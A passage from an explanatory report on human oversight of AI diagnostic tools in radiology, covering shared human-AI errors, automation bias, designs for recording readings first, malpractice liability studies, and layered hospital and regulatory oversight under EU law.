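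Her judgment would be hybrid if the tool gave her information she could not find in the images. For example, it might estimate the chance that normal-looking tissue will bleed within a day, using differences in density too slight for the eye. She could repeat the estimate or refuse to act on it, but she could not check it against the scan. Years of use might also make her judgment hybrid to some degree, if she came to look for bleeds only where the tool tends to find them.

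A hospital assessing her as an overseer needs to know how often she misses the same bleeds as the tool, which the test does not measure.

### Why shared errors weaken a check

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this problem for breast screening, using methods that engineers apply to backup systems. For the CT tool, the basic relationship is:

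P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(radiologist misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail on the same scans. It is zero if their errors are independent, and positive if their errors tend to coincide.

The table applies this to 1,000 patients with bleeds. The tool misses 10% of the bleeds, and so does the radiologist when tested on her own. In this simplified example, she accepts every correct flag, so a bleed goes undetected only if both miss it.

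| How their errors are related | Covariance | Tool's 100 misses that the radiologist catches | Bleeds that remain undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Some scans are hard for both | 0.03 | 60 | 40 |
| The radiologist sees mostly as the tool does | 0.07 | 20 | 80 |
| They miss exactly the same bleeds | 0.09 | 0 | 100 |

The radiologist is equally accurate in every row, but the number of bleeds she catches that the tool missed falls from 90 to none. A less accurate colleague could be a better overseer. A colleague who missed 20% of all bleeds, independently of the tool, would leave only 20 undetected, compared with 80 for the radiologist in the third row.

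Hybrid judgment therefore threatens oversight even when it makes people better at their jobs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 35,613 judgments of AI outputs by 416 people, across several safety-related fields. With the forms of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would have counted this as an improvement.

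An overseer and an AI system can make the same errors even when the system has not influenced the overseer. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three AI tools on 3,902 head scans that radiologists at a Stockholm hospital had already read without AI. Of 176 confirmed bleeds, the first reader, usually a trainee, had missed 24 and the best tool missed 17. Seven bleeds were missed by both, compared with about two expected if their errors had been independent. The reader missed 41% of the bleeds that the tool missed and 11% of those it found.

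Strigini and colleagues had warned that such a gap might mean that the tool influences the reader, or only that the same cases are difficult for both. In Stockholm the cause must have been shared difficulty, because the readers never saw the tool's output. The tool would still have been valuable, since it found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed. Another of the three tools found 112 of the 176 bleeds overall but only three of those 24, so it would have added very little. A hospital choosing a tool should therefore check whether it finds the bleeds its readers miss, as well as how many it finds overall.

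A larger study from Moscow, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. Of 1,101 bleeds, AI tools missed 45, radiologists with access to the AI results missed 12, and none were missed by both. But with so few misses, we would expect only about half a shared miss if the errors were independent, so finding none is unsurprising. The experts who decided which scans contained bleeds could also see both sets of results, and may have been more inclined to call a scan normal if the radiologist and the AI both had.

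Language models share errors with people too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated, quite strongly in forecasting and more modestly in a set of social-science studies. The researchers tried to make the models err differently, such as by asking for contrarian reasoning, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items, which limits how much any human check could have improved accuracy.

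Shared errors are also hard to notice, because they look like agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person with "correlation neglect", who treats the machine's agreement as independent confirmation of her own view. In the table's third row, an emergency doctor who assumed the tool and the radiologist erred independently would expect them to miss 10 bleeds between them, when the true number would be 80.

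### Making a decision and checking it

In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who both uses a tool to make decisions and oversees it is an "actor" within the process who is also supposed to watch the process from outside.

Part of the resulting conflict comes from motives, such as the wish to clear the list, and a hospital can reduce that pressure. Another part remains even when the person's motives are excellent. Once a radiologist has used a mark to reach her diagnosis, questioning the mark means questioning her own work. She can return to the images and start again if her judgment is complementary, but she may have nothing to return to if it is hybrid. Similarly, the surgeon with the misplaced overlay may be unable to see the true edge of the tumour even though she has every reason to look for it.

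Giving the two roles to different people has a drawback. Baum and Laux refer to Bainbridge's classic paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she pointed out that automation can make a person's remaining work more demanding while giving that person less practice at it. A second radiologist who only watched the tool, and never reported scans, would have no stake in clearing the list, but she would gradually get out of practice. The reporting radiologist knows the case better and may have information that the tool lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give such contextual information as a reason why full automation may not be the best use of AI in radiology.

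Besides layered oversight, Baum and Laux recommend design features that counteract the biases of someone who must do both jobs.

### Recording a view first

The simplest such feature is to make the radiologist record her reading before she sees the tool's. Strigini and colleagues preferred this order in principle because it better protects her from bias, but they recognised that hospitals might choose to show her the images and the marks together because that is faster. If a second look took one minute, a radiologist with 50 scans per shift would need another 50 minutes, and the hospital would also lose whatever time the marks would have saved her on the first look.

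Earlier research generally supports the idea. According to a review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding information or making people commit to an answer first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three such measures failed to reduce bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective designs often frustrate their users. Annoyed radiologists might type "normal" into every first reading just to reveal the marks.

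The hospital could move some unflagged scans to the top of the list too, so that a scan's position doesn't reveal whether the CT tool flagged it as suspicious. But each unflagged scan moved up would delay a patient whose scan was flagged.

A first reading protects only against output the person has not yet seen. It would do little for the intensive-care clinician, whose first impression already reflects years of alerts. The surgeon could not use it during the operation, because the boundaries she needs to judge are visible only through the overlay. She could instead compare the overlay with a landmark she can see without it, such as the edge of a bone. This would interrupt the operation and reveal a misplaced image but not misclassified tissue.

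### Bringing disagreements to light

A hospital can also let the radiologist work alone and have software compare her signed report with the tool's result. Someone then reviews the scans where the two differ. The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a commercial system of this kind, tested on 25,104 chest X-rays. The system found errors in the reports, but it also produced a considerable number of discrepancies, which an external radiologist had to review.

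The Stockholm figures show how much the extra reviewing depends on the tool. If the hospital had reviewed every scan that the best tool flagged and the first reader called normal, it would have rechecked at most 56 of the 3,902 scans to find 17 missed bleeds. With the tool that found only three of the reader's misses, it might have rechecked as many as 97.

Neither comparison would have revealed the bleeds that the reader and the tool both missed, because there was no disagreement to review. Shared errors are likely to be common in hybrid judgments, so a low rate of disagreement is poor evidence of safety. Baum and Laux suggest comparing the person's judgment with independent benchmarks, which could include the judgment of a colleague who has never used the system. Such colleagues will be hard to find if every ward adopts it.

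### Cases without AI

To find out how much people depend on a tool, a hospital has to see how they perform without it. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. Paired readings like these can show that a tool helps some readers and hinders others, which an average would hide.

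Withholding the tool from real patients puts some of them at risk. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 head scans a year and turns the tool off for 5% of them. At the Stockholm rates, those 500 scans would include about 22 bleeds. The first reader alone would miss about three, compared with one if she had the best tool and used it perfectly. The hospital could avoid most of this harm by showing her the tool's result as soon as she had signed her own reading, although these patients would still lose their priority on the list. With only about 22 bleeds a year, the hospital would also need a long time to detect a gradual loss of skill.

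Staff can also find the AI's blind spots by checking some of the cases it did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for food-assistance payments in the United States. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met their accuracy target if the AI flagged every error it was able to detect, and 17 did if it flagged only 60% of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews, the numbers were 27 and 25. The AI could not detect some types of error at all, so flagging more of the detectable errors did not help with those.

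A hospital can also test the tool without involving its overseers. The radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that each institution regularly evaluate its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). She was concerned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Such a test is expensive because experts must establish the right answer for every case. They must also work without seeing the tool's output, or their answers might contain some of the same errors.

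## Who answers for a joint decision

Suppose the radiologist and the CT tool both miss a bleed, the emergency doctor sends the patient home, and the patient suffers brain damage. The family will want somebody to explain what happened, answer their questions and face consequences if the care was poor. Someone who has to do all this is accountable. It is less obvious who should be accountable if the radiologist and the tool reached the result together.

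### The case for a named person

The tool can't be accountable. It might generate an explanation, but nobody can discipline it, and it has no money to compensate the family. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so a court can't hold it liable. Liability exists to compensate victims and deter harmful conduct, and human oversight gives courts a person they can hold liable.

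Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue from medical ethics in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that a system may accurately predict which treatment will work, but can't justify choosing it for a particular patient, whose values may favour another. They hold that AI systems lack the consciousness and moral understanding needed to be responsible for such choices. The case for holding a named person responsible doesn't depend on this claim about consciousness, since a court could not order even a conscious program to pay damages unless the law gave it legal status and property.

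Naming one person also makes responsibility harder to evade. If only "the department" answers for a report, each member can assume that a colleague checked the scan. A family that can question a particular radiologist will either hear from someone who examined the images or discover that nobody did. The radiologist might also be more careful if she knows she may have to explain herself.

### Blame without control

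Suppose the hospital bought the tool to save time and doubled the number of scans each radiologist reads at night. The tool misses a thin bleed on an image from a new scanner. A radiologist spends 40 seconds on the unflagged scan and signs a report calling it normal. The family sues her because her name is on the report, and the names of the people who chose the tool, the scanner and the staffing levels are not.

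*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when others hold her responsible for an outcome she had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the moral version "protects the integrity of the technological system", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

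Chiodo and colleagues examine a crash from March 2018, in which a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over if needed. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, partly because nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. The law held the operator criminally liable, and Chiodo and colleagues object that it did not hold the company accountable.

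If the allegation is true, the operator was at fault. But Uber had designed a job in which the operator watched a car for long periods with nothing else to do, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes before the crash. Punishing the operator for looking away doesn't settle whether the company should also have answered for the design. Similarly, even if the radiologist was careless, the hospital may have made that carelessness very likely.

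### When nobody seems to be at fault

The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. A gap arises when an automated system contributes to harm but nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

A responsibility gap can produce a moral crumple zone. Suppose the provider updates the CT tool after careful testing. The new version finds more bleeds overall but does worse on a type so rare that the test scans contained none. The hospital follows the instructions, and the radiologist studies the scan properly but can't see the faint bleed. The patient is harmed even though everyone acted reasonably. The family or the hospital's managers may still want someone to blame, and the radiologist is the easiest person to find.

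Some apparent gaps in responsibility disappear on investigation, for instance if the provider's records show that an engineer had noticed the weakness and said nothing. Other gaps are real, but medicine has always had cases of harm without fault, such as a rare reaction to a properly prescribed drug. The patient may still need compensation and an explanation, and neither requires finding someone at fault.

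### Tracking and tracing

Omeljančiuk and colleagues want clinicians to keep "meaningful human control" over AI. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential definition with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a hospital cares more about finding small bleeds than about avoiding false alarms, the tool should flag doubtful scans. Tracking fails if the provider has set a high threshold to avoid customer complaints about false alarms and the hospital can't lower it. Tracking doesn't require anyone to intervene in each case.

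Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A locum who doesn't know that the tool misses thin bleeds doesn't meet the first condition, and an engineer who knows about the weakness but thinks patient safety is only the doctors' responsibility doesn't meet the second.

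A hospital may be better placed than a single radiologist to satisfy tracking, because it can choose the tool, the patients and the staffing. But it would have to act on what its staff learn. If radiologists keep reporting bleeds the tool missed, and nobody who can change its threshold hears about them, the system isn't responding to the radiologists' reasons.

Tracing is harder for a group to satisfy. An engineer may know the tool's weaknesses, a radiologist the patients and a manager the workload, yet none of them may realise that the tool is weakest on the patients who arrive during the busiest shift. The group would satisfy tracing if someone, such as a clinical safety officer, combined what they know and accepted responsibility for acting on it, even without having read the scan. A team or hospital can therefore meet both conditions, but on this definition responsibility must still trace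 to a person.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues tie control more closely to the treating clinician. Their requirements include giving clinical judgment priority and banning forced automation. These protect the clinician's power to disagree but offer little help with a threshold or rota that somebody else has set.

### Following or rejecting the machine

Malpractice law already has a way to judge a clinician who used AI. In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The dispute is usually about the breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done. American juries hear rival experts on this question, while German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert. A doctor can breach the duty whether she decided alone or with AI.

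Some legal scholars feared that doctors would be discouraged from following unusual AI advice, because the law tends to protect those who give standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults and physicians. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

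| Participants | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Nonstandard advice, accepted | Nonstandard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

The two middle columns are the most useful to compare, because the patient received a nonstandard dose in both. American adults and German physicians judged the doctor more favourably when the AI had recommended that dose, while the AI's recommendation made almost no difference to German adults. The recommendation therefore gave some protection to a doctor who departed from standard care, contrary to what the scholars had feared.

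When the AI recommended nonstandard care, Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting the advice were statistically equivalent. Their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, about as large as the differences they found for standard advice. The result is fairly convincing for the two public samples, but the German physicians may have had a real preference for accepting the advice, which their sample was too small to establish. On average, every group rated every decision above the midpoint of the scale. In a real trial, experts and lawyers would argue over the decision, and American jurors would discuss it before reaching a verdict.

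The standard of care may come to include AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is established and accessible enough that patients can reasonably expect professionals to consider using it. A radiologist might then have to justify reading a head scan without the tool, as well as disagreeing with it.

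### When the AI saw the bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how the public would judge a radiologist who missed something that AI had found. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, one involving bleeding in the brain and the other an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

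In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

Some of this increase is reasonable, because a flag is a warning and suggests that the bleed was possible to see. But flags are often wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, and the tool flags 45 of these along with 95 normal scans. A radiologist would be right to dismiss about two-thirds of the flags, but a jury sees only the one that turned out to be correct.

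Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that lay jurors find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it. An AI's mark on the image would make the bleed easy for jurors to see.

Information about error rates helped the radiologists. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right until they learn otherwise.

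In a follow-up with 282 participants, the way the radiologist worked also affected how mock jurors judged her. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found fault with her when she reviewed the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she reviewed it twice, although she missed the bleed in both cases.

These verdicts give radiologists a reason to defer to positive flags. Calling for a further scan whenever the tool flags something is safer for the radiologist than having to explain to a jury why she disagreed, even if most of the extra scans find nothing. She still has formal authority to override the tool, but using it carries a legal risk that agreeing does not. A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording the tool's error rates and the radiologist's reasons when she makes the decision, so that a later court can consider more than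 the one flag she got wrong.

### What the hospital owes

Patients can often sue the hospital instead of the radiologist. In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm caused by its employees' negligence, a rule called vicarious liability. Health Imaging, reporting on an editorial by the Yale radiologist Jonathan Mezrich, lists it beside malpractice and product liability as a route to compensation. The patient must still prove that an employee was negligent, and the claim may fail if the radiologist is an independent contractor, as many are in the United States.

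A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example by ignoring repeated reports of missed bleeds or by staffing the night shift so thinly that nobody could check the tool. National law decides these claims. The duty in Article 26(2) of the AI Act to appoint and support competent overseers does not expressly give an injured patient a right to damages. Once the duty applies, though, a national court might treat a breach as evidence that the hospital was negligent.

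In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims over harm from AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. That answer is incomplete, because the AI Act mainly sets rules for how organisations should prevent harm and leaves compensation to other laws.

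### The provider's liability from December 2026

Patients can also seek compensation under the law on defective products, without having to show that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that enter the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly covers software and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but a software update that substantially modifies a tool can make it a new product.

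The patient has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed bleed would not normally prove a defect. If the provider says that the tool finds 90% of bleeds, nobody can expect it to find them all. A patient would have a better case if an update had left the tool unable to detect a common type of bleed.

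Under Article 13, the provider's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else also contributed to the harm. Suppose a court values the patient's losses at €300,000 and finds that a defect in the tool and a careless radiologist together caused them. The provider owes the patient the full €300,000, though national law may then let the provider recover a share from the hospital. The rule makes it harder for a provider to use the radiologist as a moral crumple zone, at least in its dealings with the patient.

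The provider also cannot rely on a warning in the manual. The European Union explains in the preamble that warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. It counts reasonable kinds of misuse as foreseeable use, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. A patient's lawyer could argue that it is just as foreseeable for a tired radiologist to trust the absence of a flag.

The directive eases the burden of proof because proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult. A court must presume a defect if the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. A patient might benefit if a tool lacked the means of oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, once that article applies. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show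 that a defect is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

A hospital that only uses the CT tool is not liable under the directive. But the directive defines a manufacturer to include anyone who develops a product for their own use, and someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back into service can also count as one. A hospital that built its own bleed detector, or retrained a purchased one for a purpose its maker had not foreseen, could face the same liability as a company. The preamble suggests that public funding would not by itself exempt the hospital.

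### Does explanation cost responsibility?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that closer cooperation between people and machines creates an "unavoidable" trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. In their route-planner example, the driver's contribution is clear if she only accepts or refuses a single route. A longer exchange reveals more of the planner's reasoning, but each answer affects later questions, so it is harder to tell which contribution led to a bad result.

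The same could happen with a doctor and a language model that exchange ten messages about a diagnosis. An investigator could read all ten and still not know whether the doctor's second question or the model's third reply led them to the wrong diagnosis. Rerunning the model with a different question would help only partly, because nobody knows what the doctor would have asked next.

This is a real difficulty, but Chiodo and colleagues haven't shown that it is unavoidable. They classify mathematically the ways a program can consult a person, but they don't measure explainability or responsibility, so they can't prove that one must fall as the other rises. A record of the exchange can also make responsibility clearer. If the log records that the model suggested a bleed and the doctor dismissed the suggestion without looking at the scan, an investigator learns something important about how each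 contributed to the decision.

In simple arrangements, responsibility may be easy to assign but still fall on the wrong person. The Uber operator could only monitor the car and intervene, which is among the least involved forms of human participation, yet was easily blamed under the law. Chiodo and colleagues warn against making the human a scapegoat in any arrangement.

For tangled cases, they look to English law on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often breathed in fibres at several employers and could not prove which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords held each negligent employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. If a worker was equally exposed for ten years at one employer and five at another, the employers would owe two-thirds and one-third of the damages. A court would probably struggle to apply this to the CT tool, because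 a high threshold, a tired radiologist and an understaffed shift can't be measured in the same unit. Under proportional liability, the victim also isn't fully compensated if one party can't pay, so Parliament restored full liability for each employer in mesothelioma cases within months.

### Answering without being the sole author

A person can be accountable for a decision without having caused all of it, so the trade-off is less severe than it seems. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. A radiologist who checks 100 scans and corrects the tool on three has a duty of care in all 100, regardless of how much she contributed to each diagnosis.

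Doctors already answer for decisions they did not make alone. A doctor who treats a patient for low potassium relies on a laboratory measurement she can't repeat at the bedside. If the result is wrong, the laboratory answers for the measurement, and the doctor can explain why she ordered the test, whether the result fitted the patient's condition and why she acted on it.

The same division works for a hybrid judgment, which the clinician could not have formed without the tool. She may be unable to explain why the tool rated normal-looking tissue as dangerous, but she can still explain what evidence she had that its ratings were reliable, and whether anything about the patient should have made her doubt this one. If she had no such evidence, she should be able to say who decided that she should use the tool anyway.

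A named person can therefore still be accountable for a jointly authored decision, though shared authorship limits what that person can fairly answer for. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes strict answerability from responsibility based on fault. It assigns fault when people fail to use a capacity they had, and treats failures in the system's design separately. The radiologist may owe the family an explanation even if she did nothing wrong, but blame and damages depend on what she could have done differently.

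Naming someone who took no part in a decision is of little use. In the later phases of Utah's pilot, a prescription can name a clinician who never considered the patient and so has no reasons to give. The radiologist with 40 seconds per scan can answer better, because she can at least describe how she worked. If she tells the family that she had no time to look properly, they next need to question whoever set her workload.

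## Oversight by teams and institutions

Radiologists don't usually decide how many scans they read in a shift, which tool the hospital buys or how readily the tool raises an alarm. Several proposals would give the people who make these decisions a role in oversight, or have others share the checking with the radiologist who signs the report.

### Deciding before anyone uses the tool

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on the subject. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned the disputed use of risk scores in US criminal justice and child protection. Green found that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they can't do so reliably. A promise of oversight can therefore make a poor algorithm look acceptable, and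 front-line staff take the blame for its mistakes.

Green proposes that agencies write a justification before they use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. They would have to explain why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy would fail at this stage, whatever oversight came with it. Agencies would then publish their justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

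A hospital that followed this procedure for the CT tool would have to show that its radiologists catch enough of the tool's mistakes, perhaps by testing them with planted errors. The procedure also addresses whether the hospital should be using the tool at all, which nobody reviewing individual scans can settle.

The main drawback is delay, including for tools that would help patients. Public approval seems better suited to a police force adopting facial recognition than to a radiology department choosing between three similar products. A software update can also make the evidence out of date. Green's view of the research is a little too bleak. Some oversight plans would pass his test, since people can improve on an AI's results in tasks where they are already the better judges.

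Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act neither require nor prevent this procedure. The nearest EU equivalent is Article 27, which requires public bodies, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess how most Annex III systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the planned human oversight. These bodies must notify the authorities of the results but do not need approval. The assessment requirement would apply to the CT tool only if the tool counted as emergency triage.

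Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that the law should regulate the person and the machine together, as one system. They start with the person's role, which might be to correct mistakes, take over when the machine fails, slow down a process that would otherwise run too fast, or give someone affected by the decision a human being to deal with. A doctor who has to correct mistakes needs time and her own evidence, while one who has to explain a refusal to a patient needs to know the reasons for it. A law that requires only "a human" does not provide for either of these needs.

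They look to human factors engineering, the study of how people perform with the equipment they use, for better rules. A regulator who took this approach would want results from ordinary radiologists using the CT tool on a busy night, not just separate proof that the tool is accurate and the radiologists are qualified. This suits hybrid judgments because nobody has to work out how much the person and the machine each contributed.

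However, the results would differ between hospitals, and somebody would have to pay for the tests. The AI Act also divides duties between the provider and the hospital, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 clearly obliges anyone to test the combination. A court might read such a duty into the word "effectively" in Article 14(1).

### Planning for overseers to fail

An arrangement that works when the hospital approves it can become less effective later. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, expects some overseers to lack competence and others to have harmful incentives, and looks to democratic theory for a remedy. Democracies hold regular elections and let courts review officials' decisions because officials may be incompetent or dishonest. These checks are based on distrust, yet they give citizens good reason to trust their government.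 The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this the "paradox of democracy".

Laux proposes six principles on this basis, mainly for public institutions. The second column of the table shows how a hospital might apply each one to the CT tool.

| Principle | Possible use in the CT example |
|---|---|
| Justification | Radiologists record their reasons in a sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the tool |
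| Periodical mandates | Permission to use the tool expires after two years unless the hospital renews it |
| Collective decisions | A committee sets the alarm threshold, so no single manager can |
| Limited competence of institutions | The department that uses the tool has no power to audit it |
| Justiciability and accountability | Patients and staff can challenge a decision about the tool before someone able to reverse it |
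| Transparency | The hospital publishes how many bleeds the tool and its radiologists miss |

These principles address failures that training can't fix. If the radiology department saves money by using the tool, its managers have a reason not to search thoroughly for missed bleeds, and an outside auditor doesn't share that reason. Laux distrusts auditors too, since they can also be incompetent or badly motivated. But a committee takes longer than a manager to change a threshold, and if overseers serve fixed terms, a departing safety officer takes with her what she has learned about how the tool behaves.

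Laux was writing about drafts of the AI Act. Articles 14 and 26 of the final Act allow a hospital to adopt the six principles but do not require any of them.

### Three layers around one scan

Gaube and colleagues are more specific about who should do what. Their framework has at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the tool or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. The table draws mainly on their radiology example.

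| Layer | Who oversees | What they see | What they can stop | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | The patient's images and history, with the tool's marks and score | The tool's output for this patient | A gradual decline over hundreds of scans, or a bleed that the tool misses too |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Rates of flags, clusters of disagreement and incident reports | The tool, for all patients or for certain groups | Errors that nobody recorded, or that an average conceals |
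| Compliance | Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators | Audit findings, reports of harm and negligence claims | The tool's use or certification, possibly across many hospitals | Failures that nobody reports, or that the formal criteria don't cover |

Suppose ten radiologists share the work, and a software update makes the tool worse at finding small bleeds. Before the update, together they caught about one small bleed a month that the tool had missed, and now they catch three. Each radiologist sees such a case roughly once every three months, which is too rarely for any of them to notice a change. But over those three months the hospital logs nine cases, up from about three. If the tool had not changed, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing nine or more, so a safety officer who reads the log has good reason to investigate.

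In the framework's example, the clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the affected kind of scan, inform the hospital's digital team and report the problem to the vendor. Regulators can order retraining or withdraw the tool's certification. The reporting radiologist can correct or ignore an output, stop displaying it and call for help, but only more senior staff can suspend the tool for everyone. This could be a problem if the tool starts flagging every scan at three in the morning. The hospital could let whoever is on duty switch it off until a senior colleague reviews the decision the next day.

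The layers also depend on each other. A missed bleed reaches the safety officer's log only if someone notices it, and radiologists whose judgments have come to match the tool's will notice fewer. Systemic overseers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from the same radiologists, such as later scans, surgeons' findings and the records of patients who returned with worse symptoms. Outsourcing can leave further gaps. Gaube and colleagues mention that outside companies may read scans out of hours with different AI systems, and the companies' corrections might never reach the hospital's log.

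Systemic review comes too late for the patients whose missed bleeds revealed the problem. It may help others if the hospital re-reads the scans left unflagged since the update and calls patients back, but a quarterly review is too slow for someone with a fast-growing bleed.

Dividing the work also makes it easier for each person to assume that another has acted. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found that responsibility could diffuse between the two overseers. In the CT example, the radiologist may assume that the safety officer is watching the trend, while the safety officer waits for a radiologist to complain. The reasons for holding a named person accountable for a report also apply here, so one person should have the duty to read the log, the power to act on it and a deadline for doing so.

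Articles 14 and 26 permit this arrangement, and the hospital's duties to monitor the tool and suspend it when necessary already belong to the systemic layer. The main costs are staff and software. A small hospital might have to share a safety officer with nearby hospitals.

### When the second checker relaxes

A simpler way to involve more people is to have two of them do the same job. If one radiologist misses 10% of bleeds, two who work independently will both miss only 1%. But each may take less care, knowing that the other will also look. If this raised each radiologist's miss rate to 30%, together they would miss 9%, compared with 10% for one careful radiologist, at twice the cost. If they also found the same bleeds difficult, the pair could do worse than the careful radiologist alone.

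The hospital can reduce this risk by hiding the first reading from the second reader and measuring each reader's results separately. It could also avoid telling the first reader which scans will get a second reading. Article 14 allows these measures but requires separate verification by two people only for biometric identification.

Radiologists are in short supply in many countries. If a hospital has only enough radiologists to give some scans a second reading, it has to decide which ones.

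### Choosing which scans get two readers

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could select which mammograms need a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and early results.

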